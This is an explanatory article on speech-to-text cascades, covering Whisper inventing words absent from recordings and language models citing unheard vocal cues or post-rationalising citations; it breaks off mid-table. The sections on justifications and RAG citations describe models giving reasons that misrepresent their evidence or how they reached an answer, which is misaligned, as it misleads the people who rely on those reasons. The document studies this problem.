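# Hallucinated justifications in pipelines that transcribe speech and then reason with a language model

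## What is a speech-to-text cascade, and what is a hallucinated justification?

A speech-to-text cascade is a system that processes speech with two separate models. A speech recogniser, most often OpenAI's Whisper, transcribes a recording. A large language model then uses only the transcript to answer a question about the recording, score it or summarise it, and often gives reasons for the result. A hallucinated justification is a reason from such a system that cites words, sounds or events absent from the recording.

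Cascades are widespread, though some voice agents now use other designs. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a tutorial for developers, describes a chain of recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser as the architecture of all production voice agents. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents*, however, lists such a chain beside two designs that use direct-audio models, which take encoded audio as input and need no separate transcript. OpenAI still recommends the chain to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages. Clinics also use cascades to draft notes of consultations.

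### One recording, step by step

Suppose a heating company phones a customer after a repair and wants software to judge whether the customer is satisfied. The customer pauses for two seconds, says "um, the heating works again, I suppose" in a flat voice, and sighs. Someone else in the room talks over the last words.

The recogniser builds up text from the sound using tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output here is "The heating works again, I suppose. Thank you so much." The customer never said the last four words. Whisper sometimes adds text of this kind, and the phrase is realistic. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the invented text in transcripts from seven recognisers and found "thank you" in the invented text from all seven.

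Ordinary software then pastes the transcript into a prompt, under an instruction such as "Decide whether this customer is satisfied and give your reasons". The language model replies that the customer is satisfied, because the heating works again, the customer thanked the company, and the customer's voice was warm. The recording supports only the first reason. The thanks appear in the transcript but not in the recording, and the transcript doesn't describe the customer's voice at all.

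### What the transcript leaves out

Plain text has no place for vocal cues, the information carried by how somebody speaks: tone, pitch, pauses, volume. How much that matters depends on the question. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the loss as an "acoustic surplus":

acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus is close to zero for a question about a news item's topic, because the words are enough to answer it, but it can be large for sarcasm or emotion. Billa paired Whisper with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and this cascade identified the correct topic, out of four, for 85.0% of spoken news items. It identified the correct emotion, out of seven, for 51.8% of lines from the television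 series *Friends*, and scored 60.0% on a yes-or-no sarcasm test where guessing would give about half. The tasks also differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing tone alone. Access to the audio doesn't guarantee better results either. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a direct-audio model, scored 68.1% on sarcasm but only 51.9% on emotion.

Silence and hesitation disappear as well, because developers train recognisers to produce clean, readable text. Kumar, Mishra and Lone (2026), in *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition*, studied short video interviews in which people were often ambivalent about changing their behaviour. Only 7% of the Whisper transcripts contained any filler word such as "um". A deleted "um" still leaves a gap between the timestamps that Whisper attaches to stretches of text. Kumar and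 colleagues recovered some signs of hesitation from those gaps, which a transcript without timestamps does not record.

Overlapping voices seem to cause mostly omissions. In one conversational dataset in *Who Spoke What When?* (2026), 32% of segments contained overlap, and those segments produced about 90% of the total error. In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), two sizes of Whisper mainly dropped speech and seldom invented it when one utterance was laid over another by up to a second. A cascade must also work out who is speaking, and mistakes there can change what a sentence counts as evidence for. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, point out that if the software attributes a patient's reported symptom to the clinician, the complaint is recorded as a clinical finding.

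Then there is the recogniser's own uncertainty. At each step a recogniser computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) gives the usual conversion into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

A word's confidence is then commonly the mean of its tokens' confidences, so a word made of two tokens at 0.95 and 0.85 gets 0.90. Recognisers can also keep rival versions of the whole sentence, either as a ranked list or as a lattice, which is a network of alternative word sequences. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, describes the lattice as richer than the list. Most of this information stays inside the recogniser, so a word with a confidence of 0.99 looks the same in the transcript as one with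 0.40.

### Two tests for each cited item

A single justification often contains several claims, some sound and some not, so it makes little sense to judge it as a whole. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) follows a method for checking long generated texts, which splits a text into its smallest claims and verifies each one against a source. A cascade has two sources, the transcript and the recording. A claim is grounded in the transcript if a reader can find it in the text that the language model received, and grounded in the recording if a listener can hear it in the audio. The call to the heating customer includes an example of each combination.

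| In the transcript? | In the recording? | Invented example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "The customer confirmed that the heating works again." | The evidence is sound |
| Yes | No | "The customer thanked the company." | The recogniser invented the words and the language model cited them correctly |
| No | Yes | "The customer sighed." | The language model guessed, and the guess happened to be true |
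| No | No | "The customer's voice was warm." | The language model invented the evidence |

The thanks and the warm voice are both hallucinated justifications, but they need different remedies. A supervisor who checks the reasons against the transcript will find "Thank you so much" there and accept the claim. They would have to listen to the audio to learn that it is false. They should reject the claim about the warm voice from the transcript alone, if they remember that text cannot show how a voice sounded. Better speech recognition would remove the false thanks but might not stop the language model from claiming that the voice was warm.

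The sentence about the sigh is not a hallucinated justification by definition, because the customer did sigh. However, the language model had no access to the sound and could have written the same sentence about a caller who never sighed.

Some cases are hard to classify. Barański and colleagues told their annotators to mark only text that "has no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal", which excludes misheard words, but a misheard word can still become false evidence. In one of Billa's test questions, a speaker mentioned "a mountie at a subway" and Whisper transcribed "a mountie" as "Amante". Without that clue to Canada, the language model chose New York City instead of the correct answer, Toronto. A reason that quoted "Amante" would fail the recording test even though somebody did speak at that moment. Claims about an absence are also difficult. "The customer answered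 without hesitating" fits the cleaned-up transcript even though the hesitation is audible in the recording.

Researchers also disagree about the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, questioned it as a metaphor for what language models do. In a perspective article from psychiatry, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to recognisers. In people, a hallucination is a false perception, while a confabulation is an invented memory that fills a gap without any intent to deceive. A language model perceives nothing, so they prefer "confabulation" for its errors. A recogniser does convert sound into text, so they find "hallucination" more fitting when it transcribes words nobody spoke, though only as a functional analogy, since the software experiences nothing. In their usage, the customer's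 thanks are a hallucination and the warm voice is a confabulation. Speech researchers mostly say "hallucination", and the choice of word doesn't change the result of either test.

### Wrong answers, false evidence and idle evidence

A hallucinated justification is easy to confuse with a wrong answer, but either can occur without the other. Billa looked at news items that were misclassified by both a cascade and a direct-audio model with the same underlying language model. The transcription was correct in 81% of these shared errors. One headline about Cisco and Microsoft was classified as business, while the answer key listed it under science and technology. A system that quoted that headline as its reason would have given true evidence for a wrong answer. Conversely, the heating customer may be satisfied without showing it much, but the thanks are still false. A test that scores only the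 verdict would count that call as a success.

A justification can also cite words that are in the recording even though the answer did not depend on them. Most of what researchers know about this comes from text-only systems that answer questions using passages supplied by a search step and cite those passages. This research therefore tests the link between the text and the stated reason, but not the speech recogniser. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful when the model had the document in front of it, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from its training and then attach a passage that agrees. The citation is correct, and a reader cannot distinguish it from a faithful one. They call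 this post-rationalisation and report it for up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model and added control runs with nothing planted. They had the model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model first named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which now contained the planted words. The citation moved for 52 of 371 claims (14%) on one set of Wikipedia questions, for 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on two other Wikipedia sets, and for 2.9% on web text. A citation that moves this easily is responding to matching words. This is good evidence about the second citation but somewhat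 weaker evidence about the first, which may have named the passage the model actually used.

Something similar could happen in the heating call. If the prompt mentions that most customers are happy after a repair, the language model might choose "satisfied" because of that remark and then quote "the heating works again" in support. The quotation would pass both tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can persuade people and still misrepresent how the model reached its output. Checking whether the quotation affected the verdict requires deleting the quoted words from the transcript and running the model again to see whether the verdict changes. An unchanged verdict would only suggest that the quotation had no effect, because other words in the call may have been enough to support the verdict.

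### Why word error rate misses an invented sentence

Developers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a correct one, using as few edits as possible, and counts the words that the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words actually spoken

If "the heating works again I suppose" is transcribed as "so the heater works again suppose", the transcript has one insertion ("so"), one substitution ("heater" for "heating") and one deletion ("I"). Three errors in six spoken words give a WER of 50%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors and their number isn't limited by the number of words spoken.

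If the recogniser gets all six words right but adds "Thank you so much", the four insertions give a WER of 67%, which anybody would notice. If the same four words are added to an otherwise perfect transcript of a ten-minute, 1,500-word call, WER is 0.27%. Real transcripts have other errors too. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that current recognisers routinely score below 5% on curated test recordings. At 5%, the call's transcript would contain 75 errors, and WER would not show whether four of them formed a sentence that nobody spoke.

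WER also gives every word equal weight. Tay and colleagues warn that a recogniser may complete speech that breaks off, and that the difference between "delete" and "delete all" matters greatly for a voice agent that can act. The extra "all" counts as one insertion, the same as a stray "so". *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about omissions. If someone dictates eleven sentences of roughly equal length, a WER of 9% can come from scattered single-word mistakes or from losing one entire sentence and getting everything else right.

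A high word error rate (WER) does not reliably indicate a hallucination either. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), a study of 20 recognisers, includes an example in which one version of Whisper turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?". The WER was 75%, but human judges considered it a mishearing, not a hallucination. Another version turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you.", with a WER of 100%, and the judges did consider that a hallucination. In the clips of company earnings calls annotated by Barański and colleagues, transcripts with and without invented text had heavily overlapping WERs. Some with invented text had a WER of only 6.25%, or one error per sixteen words. The researchers chose clips on which the seven recognisers disagreed, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often inventions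 occur in ordinary use.

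## Why does Whisper write words that nobody said?

Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time, and each token depends on both the sound and the text already written. When the sound contains little or no speech, the earlier text and the patterns in Whisper's training transcripts influence the output most, often producing a fluent phrase that nobody said. Researchers have good evidence for this explanation but haven't traced the whole process inside the model. Their experiments compared transcripts with recordings but didn't include the next step of the pipeline, in which a language model reasons from the transcript.

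### From sound to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI designed and trained Whisper. Software cuts a recording into 30-second windows and pads anything shorter with silence, so a two-second clip is followed by 28 seconds of silence. It then turns each window into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second.

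Two neural networks process the spectrogram. The encoder converts it into lists of numbers that represent the sound, and the decoder produces the text. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". It predicts the next token from the text so far, as the model behind a chatbot does, but it also receives the encoder's output. The probability of a whole transcript is therefore a product:

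P(transcript | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | audio, token 1) × P(token 3 | audio, tokens 1 and 2) × …

In clear speech, the audio leaves little doubt about each token. In the call to the heating customer, the decoder might give "works" a probability of 0.97 after "The heating". (All probabilities here are invented for illustration.) After "I suppose", the recording contains only a sigh and somebody else's muffled voice. The decoder might now give "Thank" a probability of 0.30 and the marker that ends the transcript 0.25, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so it writes "Thank". The next token, "you", might then get 0.95 almost regardless of the sound, because it follows "Thank". Most of an invented phrase can therefore have high confidence even though its first word was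 a weak guess. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) also identifies this dependence on earlier output as making the problem worse.

Before Whisper's decoder writes the first word, it computes a probability for a special "no speech" marker, and the software around it can discard the text if that probability is high. OpenAI included a sample of audio windows without speech in the training data. Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone could not reliably identify such windows, so they combined it with the average probability of the written tokens. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out that this design has a weakness because the same decoder writes the text and supplies the probabilities used to reject it.

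### Why subtitle phrases recur

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. OpenAI filtered out many poor transcripts, including ones that covered only part of the speech or did not line up with it, but a collection of that size will still contain text that nobody speaks. For example, when a clip's transcript ends with the subtitle credit "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", the training data pairs those words with music or silence.

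Radford and colleagues, who developed Whisper, saw a similar effect in early versions, which often inserted plausible but wrong names for the people speaking. Many training transcripts labelled each speaker by name, and 30 seconds of audio rarely includes the speaker's name, so the model learned to guess. They removed the behaviour by briefly training Whisper further on transcripts without such labels. This is fairly direct evidence that conventions in the training text can lead the model to invent words.

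The phrases Whisper invents most often also look like captions. For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected 121,378 transcripts that Whisper large-v3 had produced from recordings without speech. "Thank you" accounted for 24.76% of them, "thanks for watching" for 10.32% and the Amara credit for 0.46%. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) lists similar phrases in other languages, such as the Malay for "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued".

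### How one window affects the next

Whisper processes a long recording one window at a time. The decoder predicts timestamps as well as words, and the software uses the timestamps to decide where the next window starts, so a wrong timestamp can make it start in the wrong place. The software may also give the decoder the text of the previous window as context, which helps with ambiguous words but also passes on mistakes. For example, if the text of a call's first window ends with an invented "Thank you so much", the decoder receives those words as context for the second window.

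Radford and colleagues found that this context lowered the word error rate on five of seven collections of long recordings and raised it on the other two, in one case from 4.61% to 6.16%. They therefore withhold the context when the previous window was hard to decode. They report that even with such precautions, Whisper can still repeat phrases or produce transcripts "entirely unrelated to the actual audio."

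To test longer recordings, Barański and colleagues added sounds to 80 spoken clips, each about ten seconds long, that large-v3 had transcribed correctly. With one second of extra sound before or after the speech, 0.3% of the transcripts contained a loop (a repeated piece of text) or a familiar invented phrase. The share rose to 11.9% with 10 seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Most of these were loops. Adding 30 seconds always pushed the recording past Whisper's first window, which probably contributed, but it also increased the amount of sound without speech, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

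### Invented sentences in interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of the problem. It used interviews from the research archive AphasiaBank, some with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and some with a control group. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds, and sent each one twice to OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in spring 2023. A program flagged segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the correct transcript. The researchers then read the flagged segments and confirmed invented text in 187 of them, or 1.4% of all segments. The paper's summary gives the rate as roughly 1% of transcripts.

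In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter" and added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The second run began the same way but continued with instructions for dipping sticks in egg wash. Both additions make sense as the next line of a recipe, as one would expect from a decoder that had already written recipe-like text and had no more speech to transcribe.

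Of the transcripts with invented text, Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% to be harmful: 19% described violence or contained sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated a broadcaster or directed the reader to a website. A few fell into more than one group.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The researchers suspected pauses as a cause, and a voice activity detector found no voice in 41% of the average aphasia segment, against 15% for the controls. Within each group, however, segments with and without invented text differed only slightly in their share of non-vocal time. In the aphasia group, the averages were 42.4% and 40.6%. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, a larger share of non-vocal time was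 still associated with more inventions, but so was a larger number of spoken words. Pauses therefore seem to raise the risk, but they don't seem to explain most cases.

The count of 187 is probably too low. The program looked for text that changed between runs, so it would have missed a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching" if it came out the same both times.

In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced invented text. Some of the improvement was likely due to chance, because they had selected segments that had already failed. But in the spring these segments had failed in 312 of 374 runs, or 83%, and a fall to 6% is too large to be mostly chance. The researchers credit updates that OpenAI made in late November. One update let users skip stretches of silence, though the researchers did not use that option. They also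 re-ran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new case of invented text.

### Recordings without speech

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any word Whisper writes is invented rather than misheard. Barański and colleagues assembled 301,317 such files from collections of everyday sounds, plus artificial noise and pure silence. They removed all music and anything tagged as speech, singing or another human voice. Whisper large-v3 still wrote letters or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

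How often Whisper invented text depended more on the length of a file than on the kind of sound. The researchers cut or extended 200 of the files and found invented text in 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. Across six categories of sound, such as animals and natural sounds, the rate varied only between 31.4% and 48.9%. Changing a file's length also tended to change the invented text, which matched the original file's in at most 31% of cases. The text sometimes reflects the sound. In one example from Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog", but in another it transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you".

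Zolkepli's September 2026 benchmark shows that the versions of Whisper developers use now still write words that nobody said. Large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of an empty room, and for 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. The rate was 97.0% on 600 music clips, although some of those may contain singing. The room tone figure is imprecise because each clip accounts for 2.4 percentage points.

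Newer versions did somewhat better than older ones on the non-speech sounds. Large-v2 wrote words for 98.8% of clips and turbo, a faster version of large-v3 with a much smaller decoder, for 80.7%. But turbo handled repetition worse than large-v3. Zolkepli built clips that repeat a word or phrase a known number of times. In the worst 5% of cases, turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as the clip contained, while large-v3 mostly kept to the right number.

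### Recordings of ordinary speech

The 89.9% rate is for non-speech sounds and doesn't carry over to ordinary transcripts. Zolkepli also ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections, and counted a transcript as a failure if it repeated a token at least six times in a row or included words where a voice activity detector found no speech. The failure rate was 54.70% for AudioSet, which consists of YouTube clips with a lot of background noise, 2.94% for meetings recorded with distant microphones, and about 0.01% (one clip) for a curated collection of read speech.

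Much of this difference comes from how people prepare the recordings. GigaSpeech contains podcasts and YouTube videos, much like AudioSet, but only 0.41% of its clips failed. Its creators had cut the clips to fit the speech, which removed most of the pauses and music on which Whisper invents text. A test on clips trimmed this way will therefore make a recogniser look safer than it would be on a raw phone call. The low rates are also minimums, because neither criterion detects a fluent sentence that Whisper invents while somebody is speaking.

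Atwany and colleagues looked for hallucinations by giving a language model, GPT-4o mini, the correct transcript and the recogniser's transcript and asking it to classify the errors. By this measure, Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 0.3% of audiobook clips, 4.5% of clips from medical conversations, 15.8% from home recordings and 17.6% from air traffic control. The researchers also estimated how far each collection differs from audiobook speech by comparing the numbers a model computes internally for each. Across the collections, the increase in hallucinations had a correlation of 0.91 with that difference, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Unfamiliar audio thus seems to be a risk even when somebody is speaking throughout, although a correlation over about a dozen collections can't show which feature of the audio is responsible.

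The percentages depend heavily on the judge, GPT-4o mini. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 60% of examples, while two humans' labels matched on 71%. The model also received only text, so it had to infer from spelling whether a wrong phrase sounded like the audio.

### Why published rates differ so much

Even for one version of Whisper on audio without speech, researchers have published very different rates:

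| Study | Audio | What counted as a failure | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | Any letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Any words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 sounds from the FSD50K collection | Any words | 89.9% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,621 sounds from the FSD50K collection | Any text left after the no-speech check | 21.35% |
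| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 city sounds | Any text left after the no-speech check | 76.08% |

The room-tone results depend on how hallucination is defined. Whisper produced output for all 42 clips, but 16 of the outputs were only punctuation or similar non-word output. A stray full stop is unlikely to mislead a language model that reads the transcript, so for a cascade it is more useful to count words than to count any output.

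The two FSD50K results are harder to reconcile. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used the broader definition and still found a much lower rate. They tested a different selection of clips and used OpenAI's software, which discards text when the probability of "no speech" exceeds 0.6. Zolkepli used greedy decoding, did not tell Whisper which language to expect, and switched off the feature that retries a difficult window with more randomness. There may also be an error, because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala list the same rate, 21.35%, for the much smaller Whisper small.

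Decoding settings can greatly change how often Whisper invents text. With Whisper medium, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found invented text in 13.08% of non-speech clips when the software discarded text above a "no speech" probability of 0.4, and in 42.75% when the limit was 0.7. Barański and colleagues found that, on speech with added sounds, the rate rose from 19.5% when the software kept one candidate transcript while decoding to 28.2% when it kept five. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, doesn't offer several of the safeguards in OpenAI's software, so a company can download the same model and get more invented text.

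The measured rate also depends on how much audio is counted as one unit. In *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) report that a researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and that a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These accounts are informal, and Schellmann is one of Koenecke's co-authors, but they don't contradict a rate of about 1% in short clips. An hour of audio contains 360 ten-second stretches. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance of finding some in the hour would be 1 − 0.986^360, or about 99%.

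### Is the problem specific to Whisper?

Koenecke and colleagues thought at the time that the problem was specific to Whisper. They sent their 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable invented text. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not show how often the other services invented text in other recordings. Later work has found the problem in other recognisers, including all seven in *HALAS*. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%.

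Other speech recognition services are also less accurate for people with aphasia. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six services, including Whisper, using transcripts from October 2023. All six had a word error rate 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group.

Models trained on Whisper's transcripts may also have learned to invent words. Developers often train smaller or more specialised recognisers this way, after filtering out obvious inventions. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes the examples that could teach a new model to write nothing during silence. The argument is plausible, but the benchmark did not include these models. Atwany and colleagues tested a version of Distil-Whisper, which was trained this way. Its hallucination rate was slightly lower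 than that of Whisper large-v2 on home recordings (16.0% against 17.9%) but higher on air traffic control (29.6% against 19.6%).

### What researchers know about the inside of the model

The evidence is mixed on whether the decoder's learned language patterns fully explain the invented words. If they did, models without such a decoder should invent very little. Atwany and colleagues tested two, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which have an encoder but no decoder like Whisper's. Relative to their total number of errors, these models hallucinated less than most others. But their hallucination rates on home recordings were 14.3% and 18.6%, close to the 15.8% for Whisper large-v3. Some of this could be garbled text that the judge counted as hallucination.

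Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, give a reason to suspect so. They studied two NVIDIA recognisers with a type of encoder called a Conformer. One has no memory of the text it has written, while the other tracks it with a small network. They flagged transcripts that differed badly from the correct text, mostly because the two shared no sequence of four words. A language model then checked the flagged transcripts against a strict definition of hallucination, which required the text to be fluent and substantially off-topic. Only 1 of 185 flagged transcripts from the first recogniser met the definition, compared with 8 of 116 from the second. Most of the others were ordinary recognition errors in short sentences.

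In the same study, Sayed and colleagues looked for the place in the encoder where a transcript loses its connection to the sound. The encoder is a stack of processing blocks, 18 in one model and 17 in the other. The researchers bypassed one block at a time and transcribed the recordings again. Bypassing any single middle block raised the share of flagged transcripts by at most 8.5 percentage points. Bypassing the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points in the first model and by 42 to 88 in the second, depending on the type of recording.

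The first damaged model mostly wrote garbled fragments such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and the second got stuck in repetitions. A language model judged 354 outputs from these and related interventions and classified none as a fluent fabrication. Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing the connection to the sound is necessary for a hallucination but not sufficient. Something else has to supply the fluent text. In Whisper the decoder is the obvious candidate, but the experiment did not include Whisper.

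Two studies have looked inside Whisper. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found signs of hallucination in the encoder's internal values, before the decoder writes a word. The signs were clearer in the encoder's later layers. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's internal values on non-speech clips that led to invented text and on clips that led to none. Both groups reduced inventions by altering the values they had identified, so these values affect whether Whisper writes text over non-speech audio. Neither result explains why a particular phrase appears, or whether the same process produces an invented sentence in the middle of real speech. To find out, researchers would have to alter Whisper's internal values on ordinary recordings and check the meaning of each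 output as well as its error rate.

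## Why does the language model describe things it could not have heard?

A language model writes text that fits its prompt. If the prompt contains a friendly transcript and a request for reasons, a remark about a warm voice fits well, whether or not any speaker sounded warm. Experiments support several parts of this explanation, but the most striking ones used images instead of sound.

### Text without marks of doubt

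In the heating call, nothing in the transcript marks "Thank you so much" as invented, so the language model has no basis for treating the thanks differently from the rest. A misheard word causes the same problem if it makes sense in context. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that when a recogniser writes "hypotension" for "hypertension", a language model will typically build fluent text around the mistake instead of flagging it. The argument is plausible but not backed by measurements.

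Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, measured how transcription errors affect answers. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise, transcribed the result with Whisper large-v3 and gave the transcript to a language model along with a passage containing the answer. One wrong character can change a Korean word, and in their example it turns a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into a question about the first dynasty. For 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact answer 53.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the original written questions. The 72.9% figure covers all 1,500 questions, not only the ones that Whisper got wrong.

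Jung and Choi also warned the language models that the question came from a speech recogniser, might contain errors, and needed interpreting. The two largest models scored about the same as before, and a third, SOLAR-10.7B, fell from 51.6% to 48.2%. A general warning doesn't identify the wrong word. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) instead put the recogniser's confidence scores into the prompt and trained the language model to focus on the doubtful words. This reduced needless corrections to transcripts of dysarthric speech (speech affected by poor muscle control). *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes an advice service for farmers that would pass on a list of doubtful crops, chemicals and doses, but its developers have not yet measured whether this helps.

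### What no language model can recover from a transcript

Marking doubtful words more clearly would not restore the customer's tone. Billa's acoustic surplus, I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), is the information about the correct answer (Y) that the transcript (T) loses from the audio (A). It can't be negative, because the recogniser computes the transcript from the audio and has no other source of information about the recording.

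Suppose the heating company has 100 recordings of customers who say exactly "Great, the heating works again." Fifty say it warmly and mean it. Fifty say it flatly and are being sarcastic, and the tone always settles which is which. Before anyone plays a recording, the two possibilities are equally likely, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty:

H(Y) = −0.5 × log₂(0.5) − 0.5 × log₂(0.5) = 1 bit

Listening to the audio removes all uncertainty about the verdict, so I(A; Y) is 1 bit. The transcripts are identical, so reading one removes none of that uncertainty, and I(T; Y) is 0. The surplus, I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), is therefore 1 bit, and even a perfect language model that reads only the transcripts would get only half of the verdicts right on average.

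The same limit applies to the reasons the language model gives. If it writes "the customer's voice was warm" every time, the claim is true of 50 recordings and false of the other 50. If its reasons vary between runs, the differences are unrelated to the voices.

Two changes to the example show why a good score doesn't remove the problem:

| Invented set of 100 recordings | I(A; Y) | I(T; Y) | Surplus | Best expected accuracy from the transcript |
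|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, 50 sarcastic | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 50% |
| Same words, 80 sarcastic | 0.72 bits | 0 | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| 50 start with "Oh, great" and 40 of those are sarcastic; of the other 50, 10 are | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits | 80% |

In the second set, a language model could always answer "sarcastic, because the voice was flat". Both the verdict and the reason would be true for 80 recordings, though the transcripts contain no information about either. In the third set, the transcripts do contain evidence, and "the customer began with 'Oh, great'" would be a sound reason. A claim about the voice would still be a guess based on the words.

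Sarcasm depends on both words and delivery, and the delivery is hard to guess. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared sarcastic and sincere lines from English-language sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. The sarcastic English lines tended to have louder peaks and a lower pitch. In Mandarin, longer pauses and more rises and falls in pitch were better signs of sarcasm. Earlier studies of English conflict on whether sarcasm raises or lowers pitch, so a language model that cites a typical sarcastic tone may describe the wrong one even when the speaker is sarcastic.

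### What language models add when they correct transcripts

In some cascades, a language model corrects the transcript before another model uses it. Researchers can compare the corrected text with what the speaker said, so this step is a useful test of how language models repair transcripts of speech they can't hear.

In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to correct transcripts with a simple prompt, then sorted the failures into types. One transcript of a literary passage broke off after the words "from time to time by saying", and the model added "Due to their praise of maiden pure of teeming motherhood." In another transcript, it changed the meaningless "hask capacity" to "task capacity", which looks more like English, but the researchers class the change as a mistake. These examples do not show how often such errors occur.

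Fang and colleagues then used a more careful procedure, which first asks the language model whether the transcript contains an error and later checks its reasoning. With this procedure, GPT-4o corrected more errors than it introduced. On one set of Chinese recordings, it cut the share of wrong characters from 5.06% to 4.32%. But inserted characters rose from 0.12% to 0.21%. They also rose under the other three recogniser settings tested, though an inserted character does not always change the meaning.

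In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) counted how often correction introduced errors into transcripts that were already right. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts audio, correct its own transcripts and those of a separate speech recogniser, once with the recording and once without it.

| Source of the transcript | Recordings | Correct transcripts spoiled without audio | Spoiled with audio |
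|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% |
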